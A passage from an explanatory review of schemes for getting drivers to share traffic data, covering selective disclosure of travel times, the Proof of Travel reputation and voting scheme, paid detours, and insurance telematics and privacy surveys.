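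1/(1 − ρ^(1/λ)/2),

which is always below 2. With ρ at 0.95 and λ at 1, it is about 1.9.

This guarantee depends on drivers following advice they can't check. In the example behind the figure of 20, an uninformed driver would take the safe road, so the platform hides the times and recommends the uncertain road. Li and Duan assume that the driver complies, but also that drivers who favor the uncertain roads would ignore advice to take the safe one. If drivers ignored both kinds of advice, everyone in the example would stay on the safe road and the ratio would be 20 again. Drivers do have some reason to comply, because the platform mostly recommends the uncertain road after someone has found it clear.

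### Average results on real roads

The differences are much smaller on average than in the worst case. Li and Duan used Baidu Maps data on eight roads between Shanghai Station and Shanghai Tower to estimate how often conditions changed, then simulated drivers choosing routes. With ρ and λ both at 0.95, the worst-case cost of selfish routing would be about 19 times the minimum. In the simulations, selfish drivers with full information had a total cost a little over twice the minimum.

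Two related papers change the assumptions about drivers. *Human-in-the-loop Learning for Dynamic Congestion Games* (Li and Duan, 2024) models many drivers setting out at once. The platform hides all information from a randomly chosen group and gives the rest randomised recommendations, which keeps the price of anarchy below 1.25. *To Optimize Human-in-the-loop Learning in Repeated Routing Games* (Li and Duan, 2024) models drivers who return each day and remember what they saw. Randomised advice that depends on what each driver already knows keeps the price of anarchy to at most 8/7 (about 1.14).

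The table gives the average excess over the lowest achievable cost in each simulation.

| Drivers and city | All information shown | All information hidden | Proposed scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, Shanghai | Over 100% | Over 180% | Up to 20% |
| Many at once, Beijing | About 90% | About 125% | Under 5% |
| Returning daily, Shanghai | About 20% | About 40% | Under 5% |

In all three simulations, showing drivers everything lowered total cost by roughly 15 to 30 percent compared with hiding everything. Shared data therefore helped on average even when drivers used it selfishly, although most of the avoidable delay remained.

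The evidence has limits. The first Shanghai simulation relies on about 91 readings per road from a single three-hour period. It sends out roughly one driver every two minutes, whereas the simulation of returning drivers has more than 30 cars a minute. With a discount factor of 0.95 per two-minute period, a minute saved an hour from now counts for only 21 percent of a minute saved now. A road authority would probably value the two almost equally, which would make scouting more worthwhile. The simulated drivers also behave as the theory predicts, so the results can't show whether real drivers would follow the advice.

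### False and missing reports

All three models assume that drivers report honestly what they saw and lose nothing by doing so, whereas AlSaqabi and colleagues allow for drivers who refuse over privacy concerns. Refusals do the most harm on roads that look bad, because few drivers take them. If the only driver who tries such a road doesn't report, that driver still has a slow trip, but no one else learns from it.

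Careless reports also weaken learning. Suppose half of all drivers report a clear road without looking. In the earlier example, a "clear" report should then lower x from 50 percent to only 40 percent. A platform that doesn't account for the careless drivers would lower it to 20 percent and send people down roads twice as likely to be bad as it estimates.

Some drivers may also report false hazards to keep others off a fast road. In the model of returning drivers, the platform infers conditions from GPS positions and travel times, which are harder to fake than manual reports.

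Fleets could do some of the scouting, since a company with 20 vans on the same route might send one down a road with uncertain conditions to benefit the other 19. *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information* (2026) proves that traffic settles into a unique equilibrium when a coordinated fleet shares the roads with selfish drivers, but leaves the design of the platform's messages to future work. The operator could also pay for detours, as *Coverage-Aware Routing with Approximate Equilibrium Guarantees for Location-Diversity Vehicular Crowdsensing* (2026) proposes.

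### Whether hiding information weakens the reason to contribute

If drivers share data to receive travel times, hiding the times gives them less reason to share. In the earlier reputation example, four trips of exclusion deterred a lapse if the driver's discount factor was at least 0.74. If hiding travel times reduced the value of the service from 1.5 to 1.3 per trip, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.93.

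Withholding information can also shorten trips by reducing congestion, but drivers who don't share data benefit from the lighter traffic too. A scheme could therefore improve traffic while weakening drivers' incentive to share.

In the model of returning drivers, the platform hides the hazard beliefs but often recommends an uncertain road when it is clear and rarely when it is bad. Suppose the road is clear half the time, and the platform recommends it to 30 percent of drivers when it is clear and 1 percent when it is bad. A driver who gets the recommendation can be 97 percent sure the road is clear. The few drivers sent there when it is bad provide fresh reports. Li and Duan prove that drivers who follow the advice expect to be no worse off than if they stayed out of the scheme. But their proof counts only travel costs, so it doesn't show that drivers would accept the loss of privacy.

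Drivers can also open another app. If ρ is 0.95 and λ is 1, the bound of 1.9 for selective disclosure holds as long as at least half of drivers rely on one platform alone, according to Li and Duan. If only a fifth do, the bound rises to about 4.2. A platform that hides travel times may push drivers towards a competitor that shows them, which would weaken the scheme further.

An operator could announce altered travel times instead of hiding the real ones. *Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (2026) derives conditions under which such announcements keep traffic flowing freely on parallel roads, and measures their credibility by how far they differ from the truth. Regular drivers would notice a large difference on arrival. Drivers may also interpret the same announcement differently, and *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian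 Congestion Games* (2026) examines how to design information for drivers who disagree about road conditions.

Safety limits what an operator can hide. Li and Duan's examples of hazards include black ice, and a platform that recommends a possibly icy road without warning the driver risks their life as well as their time. Hiding a known patch of ice would also conflict with the European rules on safety warnings, where they apply. These schemes are better suited to ordinary congestion.

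The scheme for many simultaneous drivers could strengthen the incentive to share. Li and Duan choose the uninformed group at random, but an operator could fill it with drivers who don't share data, so that contributors are more likely to receive recommendations. The best group size changes with traffic, however, and the number of drivers who don't share would rarely match it. If there were too many, the operator would have to give some of them recommendations anyway or accept more congestion.

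## Simulations of Proof of Travel and other reputation schemes

Theorists can study sharing, honesty and congestion separately, but a working scheme has to handle them together. Researchers can test such schemes by simulating cars on a road map and applying reward rules to them. One of these schemes, Proof of Travel, gives cars a reputation for the distance they cover while reporting data. *Proof of Travel for Trust-Based Data Validation in V2I Communication Part I* (Suo, Zhao and Sarma, 2021) is an early draft of this work. Suo and colleagues published a revised version in an engineering journal in 2023, with different game theory and a smaller claimed benefit.

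### How a car proves its trip

Suppose Ana's car passes several roadside units on the way to work. It collects proof of the trip as follows:

1. The car sends the first unit a signed request. This contains the car's public key (a number that others use to check its signatures), the time, its position and speed, and any event it has observed.
2. The unit checks the signature and whether the contents are plausible. For example, it may reject a report of roadworks that are far from the car.
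3. If the request passes, the unit sends back a location signature. This is a signed record of the unit's key, the car's key, the time and a hash of what the car reported. A hash is a short code calculated from a longer text, and changing any part of the text changes the code.
4. At the next unit, the car attaches this location signature to its new request. The unit checks that the signature belongs to the car, hasn't expired and came from a legitimate unit nearby.
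5. The second unit issues its own location signature, which also contains a hash of the first one.

The hashes link the signatures into a chain. If Ana changed an old signature to claim a longer trip, its hash would no longer match the one in the next signature. The operator can also check whether the whole trip makes sense. Two signatures issued two minutes apart by units five miles apart would mean the car had averaged 150 mph.

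Someone who records Ana's signatures over the air can't use them without her car's private key. Ana could give an accomplice the key and the whole chain, but one of them would still have had to drive the distance. An attack using a van with ten stolen onboard units is harder to stop, because the van could collect ten chains on one trip. Suo and colleagues cite earlier work that detected fake identities with 98 percent accuracy, but only when each vehicle had at least 15 location signatures. Collecting that many could take weeks where roadside units are sparse.

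The chain leads to two kinds of reward. In the long term, the car gains reputation from its verifiable vehicle miles travelled, the distance that roadside units have signed for. In the short term, drivers with enough reputation can earn payments by voting on whether reported events are real.

### From miles to a score

The later version converts miles into a score with a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again:

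score = maximum/(1 + exp(−k(x − m))).

In this formula, x is the number of verified miles, m is the number of miles at which a car reaches half the maximum, and k sets how steep the curve is. With k at 0.025 and m at 200, a car with 240 miles has 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 percent of the maximum. With k at 0.05 and m at 300, the same car has about 5 percent.

| Verified miles | k = 0.025, m = 200 | k = 0.05, m = 300 |
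|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | Almost 0% |
| 200 | 50% | 1% |
| 240 | 73% | 5% |
| 300 | 92% | 50% |
| 400 | 99% | 99% |

The operator's choice of k and m therefore has a large effect on newcomers and almost none on established drivers. With either setting, a driver who has passed 400 miles gains almost nothing from further sharing unless old miles expire.

The 2021 draft used a different formula, meant to reward cars for collecting more signatures as well as for travelling further. It added a weighted term, (n/n_max) × d̄, where n is the number of signatures, n_max is the most a car could collect in the area and d̄ is the average distance between signatures. If d̄ refers to successive signatures, the term instead shrinks as a car collects more signatures over the same distance. On a 10-mile trip with n_max at 20, a car with 2 signatures gets (2/20) × 10, or 1 mile, before weighting, while a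 car with 11 signatures gets (11/20) × 1, or 0.55 miles.

### Voting on a crash

When a car reports a crash, the roadside unit collects votes from other cars nearby. A car may vote only if its score reaches a threshold, and all eligible votes count equally. In a simplified version of this game, suppose that voting costs a driver 1 cent's worth of trouble and that each supporter of an accepted true report earns 3 cents. An accepted false report is worth 6 cents to each driver who voted for it, perhaps because it clears the road ahead.

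| Driver's choice | Enough votes agree | Too few votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| Vote truthfully | Gains 2 cents | Loses 1 cent |
| Vote for a false report | Gains 5 cents | Loses 1 cent |
| Don't vote | 0 | 0 |

Suppose there are 20 eligible drivers and the unit requires 12 matching votes. If all 20 are willing to cheat, universal cheating is a Nash equilibrium, because each driver gains 5 cents by cheating and would lose 1 cent by being the only one to tell the truth.

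Proposition 1 in the later version shows that this equilibrium disappears if enough drivers are unwilling to cheat. If 8 refuse, the other 12 still have just enough votes to get a false report accepted, but if 9 refuse, the remaining 11 don't, and each would lose 1 cent by trying. In general, the number who refuse must be greater than the number of eligible voters minus the number of votes required.

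Nine honest drivers are barely enough to block cheating, since one mistake by any of them would give the cheaters their twelfth vote. The nine also can't confirm a real crash without votes from at least three of the drivers who would have cheated if they could. Those drivers have a reason to help, because each gains 2 cents by voting truthfully if everyone else does. Requiring 16 votes would reduce the number of honest drivers needed to block cheating from nine to five, but confirming a real crash would then require 16 witnesses.

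However, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody votes, no matter how many drivers are honest. A driver who votes alone can't reach the required 12, so they lose 1 cent and would do better not to vote. The proof therefore doesn't show whether drivers will take part, which is the main problem Proof of Travel is supposed to solve.

The operator could remove this equilibrium by paying slightly more than 1 cent for every vote, including unsuccessful ones, but that would also reward drivers who vote without looking. If cars vote automatically using their own sensors, each vote takes almost no effort, and the important decision is whether the driver or carmaker leaves the feature switched on.

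### The simulated motorway

Suo and colleagues compared Proof of Travel's voting rule with ordinary plurality voting, in which every nearby car may vote, on a simulated two-lane stretch of Interstate 80 in Wyoming. In the 2021 draft, 200 vehicles with a radio range of 500 metres drove at up to 60 mph for 1,000 simulated seconds. Between 10 and 50 percent of the vehicles were malicious. Under both rules, a report passed if at least two thirds of the votes supported it.

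An event counted as invalid if the roadside unit accepted a false report or failed to confirm a real one. The draft assumed that the more a malicious group valued an attack, the more of its cars it would get over the voting threshold. The table shows the results when half of all vehicles were malicious, alongside those of a simple calculation done without traffic simulation.

| Who may vote | Invalid events in the simulation | Simple calculation |
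|---|---|---|
| Every car | Over 80% | 81% |
| Honest cars and 70% of malicious ones | About 70% | 68% |
| Honest cars and 30% of malicious ones | Under 30% | 33% |

The calculation assumes that all honest cars qualify and that the unit takes five votes at random, at least four of which must be correct. If 30 percent of malicious cars qualify, for example, they make up 23 percent of eligible voters, and the chance of enough correct votes is 67 percent. The close match suggests that the results depend mostly on how many malicious cars the researchers allowed to vote. The simulation doesn't test whether the need to collect miles would keep the others out.

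The later version directly sets the proportion of eligible voters who are unwilling to cheat, using values of 30, 50 or 70 percent. This corresponds more closely to Proposition 1, but the simulation still assumes this proportion, which is the hardest thing to determine.

The later version also claims a smaller benefit, an improvement of at least 10 percent. The 2021 draft reports that Proof of Travel reduced the proportion of invalid events by at least 20 percent, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from just over 80 percent to about 70 percent unless the starting proportion was close to 88 percent. The two versions make different assumptions about cheating, so the 10 percent figure doesn't disprove the 20 percent one, but it is safer to rely on.

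Even with Proof of Travel, large numbers of malicious cars greatly reduced how many correct events were confirmed. In the draft's simulations with five required votes, plurality voting and Proof of Travel each confirmed about 80 correct events a minute when 10 percent of cars were malicious. When half were malicious, plurality voting confirmed 10 a minute and Proof of Travel a little over 20.

In the draft's simulations of heavy traffic, with 35 to 45 vehicles per mile, confirmation took from about half a second to two seconds. Requiring 12 votes instead of 5 added almost a second, while checking proofs of travel added less than half a second. In the later version, delays exceeded a minute in sparse traffic.

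Delays like this could be normal in the early years of V2I, when few cars have the equipment. At the draft's traffic levels, about 25 cars are within range of the roadside unit at any time, so it can collect 12 votes quickly if they all have radios. If only one in ten has a radio, two or three can vote immediately and about four more arrive each minute. The unit would then wait more than two minutes for 12 votes, even if every equipped car was eligible and voted.

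### What distance leaves out

Distance driven is easier to verify than honesty, but it is a poor substitute for it. A taxi that sends plausible but false data for a year earns the same score as one that reports accurately over the same distance, because the score has no deduction for false reports.

Distance is also a poor measure of how much data a car has provided. If two roadside units are 10 miles apart, a car can earn credit for all 10 miles by sending one message to each and nothing in between. An operator that wants to see where queues form would need more frequent readings, but the score gives drivers no reason to send them.

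High-mileage vehicles gain the most. A taxi that covers 150 miles a day on equipped roads would pass 240 miles on its second day, while a commuter who covers 10 would need 24 working days. Someone who drives the same 10 miles once a month would need two years. Taxis in American pilots can also hold 60 pseudonym certificates instead of the usual 20, which lets them build longer chains. The scheme deters whitewashing least among the drivers who travel the most, since they can rebuild a lost score in days.

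Suo and colleagues count all eligible votes equally so that vehicles that travel long distances, such as taxis and police cars, don't gain too much influence. If votes were weighted by distance, an attacker who took over a few of these vehicles could outvote many ordinary drivers. Equal votes reduce this problem, but they don't help drivers on roads without roadside units, who can't earn any miles.

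Rewarding distance can also conflict with other transport policies. A city that charges drivers by the mile to reduce congestion would undermine that charge if it also gave them points for every mile. Suo and colleagues present the points as a way of encouraging drivers to use connected roads, but some drivers might take longer routes to collect them.

Finally, the points need to be worth something to drivers. Suo and colleagues cite the navigation app Waze, which ranks its users by points, and studies in which people shared content online to gain respect. Respect is a weaker motive if nobody else sees the score, and the income from voting would probably be small. A commuter who gained 2 cents from one vote a week would earn about a dollar a year. If sharing data costs 2 cents' worth of privacy and inconvenience per trip, as in the earlier 100-driver example, 500 trips a year would cost that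 commuter 10 dollars. The operator would have to add something more valuable, such as toll credits or priority at traffic lights.

### Who the mileage requirement deters

Honest drivers were making their trips anyway, whereas attackers have to make trips they don't need. The 2021 draft turns this difference into a condition. An attack is worthwhile only if its reward is greater than

(miles required × cost per mile × N)/2,

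where N is the largest number of honest cars that might vote. If attackers need 240 miles per car at 10 cents a mile and up to 20 honest cars may vote, the reward must be more than 240 dollars.

This formula assumes that attackers win if they have at least half as many votes as the honest drivers. Under the draft's two-thirds rule, that is enough to block a true report but not to get a false one accepted. To get a false report accepted, attackers need twice as many votes as the honest drivers, and the same reasoning gives a minimum reward of 960 dollars. Proof of Travel is therefore better at stopping false crash reports than at stopping attackers from blocking true ones.

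Both figures also assume that the attackers use their miles only once. If nobody detects the attack, the cars keep their scores and can attack again. Five attacks would cut the travel cost per attack to a fifth, and using the van with ten stolen units would reduce it further.

An appendix to the later version, which compares the expected payoffs of normal and malicious drivers, argues that a higher threshold filters out more malicious drivers than normal ones. The expected payoff for either type is

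reward − cost per mile × (M + threshold)/2,

where M is the most miles a car can have. Suppose M is 400 and the reward is 5 dollars for a normal driver and 30 dollars for a malicious one. If each mile costs the normal driver 1 cent and the malicious driver 10 cents, normal drivers have the stronger incentive to qualify once the threshold is above about 156 miles. But if the malicious driver's reward is more than 41 dollars, no threshold up to 400 miles achieves this.

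Proposition 1 requires a minimum number of eligible drivers who refuse to cheat. The appendix doesn't show that this condition is met, because it compares normal drivers with attackers who travel only to gain reputation. A commuter who would lie to clear the road home has the same low travel costs as an honest neighbour and will pass the threshold just as easily. Raising the threshold could therefore keep out organised attackers without changing the proportion of opportunistic liars among ordinary drivers.

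### Paying drivers to go where data are scarce

Proof of Travel rewards trips that drivers were already making, so it adds little data from roads that few of them use. *Coverage-Aware Routing with Approximate Equilibrium Guarantees for Location-Diversity Vehicular Crowdsensing* simulates paying drivers to take detours. The platform announces a total budget, and drivers report their trips, their cost per extra metre and the longest detour they would accept. The platform calculates how far each driver should deviate and recommends routes that together cover as much of the city as possible.

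Each driver receives a share of the budget proportional to their extra distance times a weight. The weight is higher for cars whose usual routes are far from everyone else's. Suppose Ana and Ben compete for a budget of 4,500 units, each extra metre costs the driver 1 unit, and Ana's weight is twice Ben's. In equilibrium, they each drive an extra 1,000 metres. Ana receives 3,000 units and Ben receives 1,500, so after costs she gains 2,000 and he gains 500.

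The simulations used road maps of London and Monaco, with 14 vehicles and 20 sets of trips for each setting. The researchers compared the equilibrium detours with a plan that gave every vehicle the same target detour. They scored each by how much it reduced a coverage penalty, which is high when parts of the city are far from any vehicle's route.

With the smallest budget, the equilibrium plan reduced the penalty by up to 22.6 percentage points more than equal detours did, but this advantage disappeared in one London test where the vehicles were already spread out. With the largest budget, equal detours did better by about 10 to 32 points in the main tests. The equilibrium plan gave most of the extra driving to four or five vehicles, and spending more on them stopped helping because some of their detours would have exceeded the limit of double the original trip.

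When drivers' costs differed, equal detours left an average of between eight and nine of the 14 drivers worse off, and compensating them would have taken about 42 percent of the budget. The equilibrium plan left almost no drivers worse off and involved much less driving. In London, with differing costs and the largest budget, it increased total travel by 26 percent, compared with 70 percent for equal detours.

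These results assume that drivers report their costs and limits truthfully, but the payment rule gives them a reason not to. If Ana falsely claims that a metre costs her half a unit, the platform expects her to drive further and lowers Ben's target from 1,000 metres to 720. Ana's target rises to 1,440 metres, but she receives 3,600 units, so her gain after costs rises from 2,000 to 2,160, while Ben's falls from 500 to 180. The platform can't verify her claim, because GPS records only the route she drives and not how much she dislikes driving it.

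The model also leaves out congestion and travel time. A detour onto a quiet road may cause little delay, but a large budget could send cars through residential streets whose residents get none of the money.

### Reputation for good data

Other simulated schemes base reputation more directly on the data. *Reputation-Based Sensing Data Collection in Vehicular Crowdsensing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), from Northwestern Polytechnical University in China, describes a hybrid scheme in which a platform bargains with each vehicle separately over data collection, in an order based on reputation. The platform also plans the vehicles' routes and sells the data in a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds.

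Drivers with high scores bargain earlier, which is valuable if the best tasks or the money might run out. This gives reputation a clearer use than points alone, but newcomers may have to bargain last. Wang and colleagues report that the scheme increased participants' benefits in tests on real-world datasets. Such data can make simulated traffic more realistic, but records of past trips can't show what payment a driver would have accepted to change a trip.

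*QUIDS* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores the reliability of each vehicle's sensor by comparing its readings with those of other sensors, so a taxi gains nothing from a long record of bad measurements. The system then pays selected drivers to change their routes, based on where data are missing and how reliable each sensor is. Two unreliable sensors in the same place can partly make up for each other's errors, but sending both there leaves another area uncovered.

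The researchers tested the system on two months of air-pollution data from 29 taxis. A combined measure of coverage and reliability was 38 percent higher than without dispatching and 10 percent higher than with the best existing methods. Errors in the resulting pollution maps fell by 39 to 74 percent. This is better evidence about data quality than a simulation with invented sensors. But air pollution changes more gradually from place to place than traffic does, so nearby sensors can check one another more easily. Two cars passing the same spot a minute apart may both be right even if one reports a blocked lane and the other a clear one.

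### When the model decides how drivers behave

A simulation can show that a rule fails even when drivers cooperate, as the 12-vote requirement does on a quiet road. It can also show which assumptions affect the results most. But if the researchers wrote into the model how many drivers join, lie or leave, it can't show how many real drivers would do so.

*BEP-IM* (Zhang, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) uses ideas from psychology, including loss aversion, to keep drivers contributing in places with few participants. Loss aversion is the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Drivers receive the payments they bid for, plus a bonus if they travel far enough. If Ana misses a 4-dollar bonus, the model counts it as a loss and multiplies it by 2.25, so it weighs as much as a 9-dollar gain.

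Zhang and colleagues took the 2.25 from earlier studies of how people judge gains and losses, rather than estimating it from drivers. They also assume that drivers regard the bonus as part of their normal pay. If Ana saw it as a pleasant extra, missing it might not feel like a loss, and the scheme would have much less effect on her.

Another rule in the model affects the result even more directly. The simulated drivers prefer the farthest of any equally valuable tasks within range. Zhang and colleagues attribute this preference to a reference distance that the platform announces, which is supposed to change how drivers judge a long trip. They report that the scheme increased participation in neglected areas, but drivers who prefer distant tasks could be expected to go there. Before paying for such a scheme, an operator would need to know whether announcing a distance makes real drivers prefer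 distant tasks.

The scheme also gives drivers occasional, unpredictable rewards for improving the quality of their data. In the model's basic equation, data quality can only rise or stay the same, so the equation can't represent a driver who might let it fall and then raise it again to qualify for another reward.

*Cooperation Optimized Design for Information Dissemination in Vehicular Networks* (Banerjee, Gauthier and colleagues, 2013) uses an older approach, in which vehicles that relay one another's messages sometimes copy neighbours who are doing better. This avoids assuming that drivers calculate their best choice. A vehicle adopts a randomly chosen neighbour's behaviour with a probability of 73 percent if that neighbour's payoff is 1 unit higher than its own, and 95 percent if it is 3 units higher.

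The simulations had a tipping point. When the benefits of cooperation were low, almost every vehicle free rode, but a fairly small increase in those benefits led almost every vehicle to cooperate. If real drivers behaved this way, a slightly larger reward could have no visible effect or a very large one, depending on how close the network was to the tipping point.

In Banerjee and colleagues' basic model, faster movement made cooperation harder because it broke up groups of cooperating vehicles. When they changed the benefit calculation to count only messages that a vehicle hadn't already received, faster movement made cooperation easier, because vehicles met more neighbours with something new to send.

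The copying rule is also hard to apply to V2I. A driver can't see whether the car ahead is sharing data, or whether its driver benefits from it. To copy one another, drivers would have to learn about the benefits in some other way, such as from friends or a public ranking.

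## Experiments and surveys with drivers

In these simulations, researchers decided in advance how drivers would respond to a reward. Car insurers have offered real discounts to drivers who let the company record how they drive. Insurers use the data to set prices rather than to improve traffic, but drivers face a similar choice about whether to give up some privacy now for better treatment later.

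### What drivers did when an insurer offered a discount

Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied an early American programme of this kind. They had records of more than a million customers of one insurer in 22 states, from 2012 to 2016. The programme was for new customers only and worked as follows:

1. While buying a policy, the customer chose whether to join. Joining cut the first six-month premium by an average of 4.6 percent, however well the customer drove.
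2. The insurer posted a small device for the customer to plug into the car. It recorded mileage, night driving, high speeds and harsh braking.
3. The customer drove with the device for 100 to 150 days. It beeped at bad driving, and the insurer posted statistics about each trip online.
4. The insurer gave the customer a score and used it to adjust the premium at later renewals. Monitored drivers got an extra 7 percent off on average, but a bad score could bring a surcharge.

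Only 10 to 20 percent of new customers completed the monitoring, depending on the state and year. In the three midwestern states that Jin and Vasserman examined most closely, 15.3 percent of eligible customers completed it. Across the programme, 27 percent of those who started didn't finish, which suggests that about 21 percent of eligible customers in those three states started monitoring.

Of every 1,000 drivers who started, about 262 quit during a two-month grace period, when the insurer told them what discount to expect and let them leave without penalty. Only 8 quit later, when leaving brought the maximum surcharge. The penalty probably helped keep drivers in, but the ones most likely to quit had already left.

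The rewards were small. Jin and Vasserman's estimates imply a premium of about $780 a year, so the joining discount was worth about $18 and the average renewal discount about $27 every six months. The insurer also promised not to use the recordings when handling accident claims. Most customers still declined, so an operator can't assume that limiting its use of the data is enough to persuade drivers to share them.

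### Careful driving that ended with the monitoring

Monitored drivers made 23 percent fewer insurance claims while they had the device than they did later, after adjusting for the change among unmonitored customers over the same period. The average driver had the device for only 142 days of the six months, and Jin and Vasserman estimate that monitoring for the full six months would have cut claims by about 30 percent. They found no similar difference between the two groups in later periods, which makes it more likely that monitoring caused the drop.

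Jin and Vasserman describe the programme as a reputation mechanism, because drivers earned later discounts by showing that they were safe. The improvement suggests that drivers will change their behaviour for a reward months away. In an earlier example from the theory of reputation, a reward loses 1 percent of its value for each day of waiting. At that rate, a dollar off the premium in six months would be worth only 16 cents today, which seems too little to change how people drive. However, Jin and Vasserman can't separate the effect of the discount from the effect of being watched, and the beeps may have helped too.

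Drivers drove less carefully after they returned the device, but they kept their renewal discounts. Reputation scores that never decay have the same problem, because drivers can keep a high score after they stop doing what earned it.

Safer drivers were also more likely to join. In the six months after monitoring, customers who had completed it made 22 percent fewer claims than those who hadn't. If safer drivers are also more likely to share V2I data, the cars that share it will be driven more cautiously than average, and knowing that the operator is watching may make their drivers more cautious still. On an open road, this could make traffic look slower than it is, though it would matter little in a queue.

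### Why most drivers declined

Jin and Vasserman estimated how much customers disliked being monitored by fitting a model of their choices. The average customer would have needed an expected gain of $93, or 12 percent of the annual premium, to take part. Over 142 days with two trips a day, that is about 33 cents a trip, far more than the 2 cents assumed in the earlier 100-driver example. The comparison is rough because V2I data needn't affect anyone's premium and the $93 reflects more than privacy concerns.

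It also covers the bother of installing the device, the effort of driving carefully and any mistaken beliefs about the programme. Even the privacy part can combine a general dislike of being watched with a wish to hide something specific, such as a habit of speeding. An operator could reassure drivers who have something to hide by promising not to pass data to the police, but that would do less for those who dislike being watched whatever they do.

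Inertia may also explain some of the reluctance. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer lost $284 a year by not switching to another insurer. People who pass up that much money to avoid changing insurers might also pass up a smaller discount to avoid plugging in a device. They estimate the two kinds of reluctance separately, but can't determine how much of the $93 reflects concern about privacy. If inertia is the main cause, sharing by default would get more drivers to share data than stronger encryption would.

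The estimate also depends on how far ahead drivers look. Jin and Vasserman assume that customers consider only the first year, when the average discounts come to about $45. But the renewal discount continues after that. For someone who expects the average discount and has a burden of $93, the $18 for joining leaves $75 to recover from later renewals. With δ as the discount factor for six months, joining pays if

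27(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) ≥ 75,

which requires δ to be at least about 0.74. If there is a 15 percent chance of leaving the insurer every six months, the driver must value a dollar received six months later, if still a customer, at about 86 cents today. Many people are probably that patient. If they do think about later years, they must dislike monitoring by more than $93 for so few to have joined.

A driver who refuses to share data may care little about next year's discount or a lot about being monitored, so an operator can't measure both patience and privacy sensitivity just from how many drivers agree. The operator could separate the two by varying when drivers receive the same reward.

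The payment model of AlSaqabi and colleagues spreads privacy sensitivity evenly from 0.1 to 0.9, but Jin and Vasserman's estimates are more concentrated. The middle half of their customers have an estimated burden between $80 and $105. If that range is right, a payment of $80 would attract only a quarter of drivers and one of $105 would attract three quarters. But the estimates let the burden vary only with accident risk and recorded characteristics such as age and education. Customers who are alike in these ways can still feel very differently about privacy, so the true range is probably wider and the response to a higher payment more gradual.

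### What a larger discount might achieve

Jin and Vasserman also used the model to calculate the prices that would earn the insurer the most. The table compares these with the actual prices and a case in which the insurer must show its monitoring data to competitors.

| | Joining discount | Share of the whole market monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Actual prices | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Most profitable prices | 22.1% | 4.4% |
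| Competitors can see the data | 8.3% | 3.4% |

The shares are much lower than 15 percent because they are calculated from a group that includes drivers who chose other insurers. A joining discount almost five times as large, worth about $86, raises the share by less than half. In this case, the insurer also cuts renewal discounts by about a fifth, which puts some drivers off. It adds a 2.7 percent surcharge for customers who decline monitoring, but a larger one would drive them to competitors. According to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), these prices would increase the programme's overall benefit from about $13 to $21 per driver a year.

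When an insurer's competitors can see its data, they can offer safe drivers a better price without having paid to monitor them, so the insurer has less reason to pay for the data. A navigation company would face the same problem if it paid drivers to build a reputation that other apps could use. Jin and Vasserman suggest treating the data somewhat like a patent, with a short period of exclusive use before competitors get access. A road authority has less need for this protection because it doesn't compete for drivers.

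These figures come from a model rather than a trial. The insurer varied its joining discount over time, so the model is based partly on real responses, but the 22.1 percent figure is far above the average discount the insurer offered.

### What drivers say they would do

Surveys usually find more willingness than this. In a survey by Arity, a company that sells driver-monitoring technology, 60 percent of respondents were open to switching to insurance based on how they drive, and 52 percent would share a driving score to get a personalised price (Insurance Journal, 2026).

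Actual participation is much lower. In 2022, 16 percent of American car insurance customers were in such programmes, twice the share in 2016, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Usage-Based Auto Insurance Takes Center Stage as Satisfaction Flatlines, J.D. Power Finds*. Some of the others may never have been offered one. InsuranceNewsNet's *Rate pressure, customer churn set stage for auto insurance upheaval in 2026* reports that only 17 percent of insurers offered a programme in 2025, down from a peak of 22 percent in 2023. But large insurers are more likely to offer one. Jin and Vasserman note that insurers with programmes already served over 60 percent of the market in 2017. In their study, every eligible new customer received an invitation, but about 85 percent didn't complete the monitoring.

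Willingness to share data also varies between countries. In a Deloitte survey cited in Silicon's *Connected Driving*, 32 percent of 1,500 people in Germany said they would share no data if they owned a connected car, compared with 6 percent in China. Deloitte considered the German reluctance understandable because customers saw little benefit in the services on offer. An operator might therefore do better to improve the service, or explain it more clearly, than to offer more privacy guarantees.

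Drivers' willingness to share data also depends on who receives it. S&P Global Mobility's 2025 survey found vehicle owners wary of trusting either carmakers or technology companies to protect their data. A survey based at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands asked about a system for sharing vehicle data, and most respondents declined in every scenario that involved passing the data to third parties. The sample was mostly young, educated men, so the proportions may not apply to drivers in general. Still, a road authority that wants to pass data to navigation companies would be wise to find out how many drivers it would lose.

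### Putting a price on privacy

People can say that they value privacy without giving anything up for it. Researchers can learn more from a choice experiment, in which respondents choose between packages that differ in price and in how much data they require. The choices show how much money makes up for each loss of privacy.

In October 2014, Dutch researchers ran such an experiment with car owners at a ferry crossing in Schoonhoven. Each of the 55 people in the final sample made 12 choices between two monitored insurance policies and also said whether they would rather keep their current one. The policies differed in four ways besides price:

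- whether a GPS tracker recorded mileage or the driver entered it on a website
- whether a motion sensor recorded braking, acceleration and steering
- whether the insurer used the data to send personalised offers
- whether other companies used the data for advertising.

The discount was 0, 10 or 20 euros a month, and full cover cost about 34 euros at the time. Respondents wanted 9.54 euros a month to switch from their current policy to a monitored one. They wanted another 2.98 euros to accept the motion sensor and another 2.77 euros to accept advertising from other companies, but they would have paid 2.91 euros a month to receive personalised offers from their own insurer. They valued location privacy slightly less than privacy about how they drove.

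Most of the compensation was therefore for switching to an unfamiliar product, not for any particular loss of privacy. This fits the inertia in the American data. For someone who makes 500 trips a year, the price of the motion sensor is about 7 cents a trip. That is closer than the American estimate to the 2 cents in the 100-driver example, but it leaves out the cost of getting people to switch.

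The sample of 55 people at one ferry crossing was too small to estimate prices precisely. It was also younger and better educated than Dutch car owners overall, and education seemed to affect the price people wanted. Respondents with degrees wanted 4.42 euros a month to switch, while those without wanted 21.33 euros. The groups were so small that the gap could be partly chance, but if it is real, the national average would be higher than 9.54 euros.

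### When drivers feel that the data are theirs

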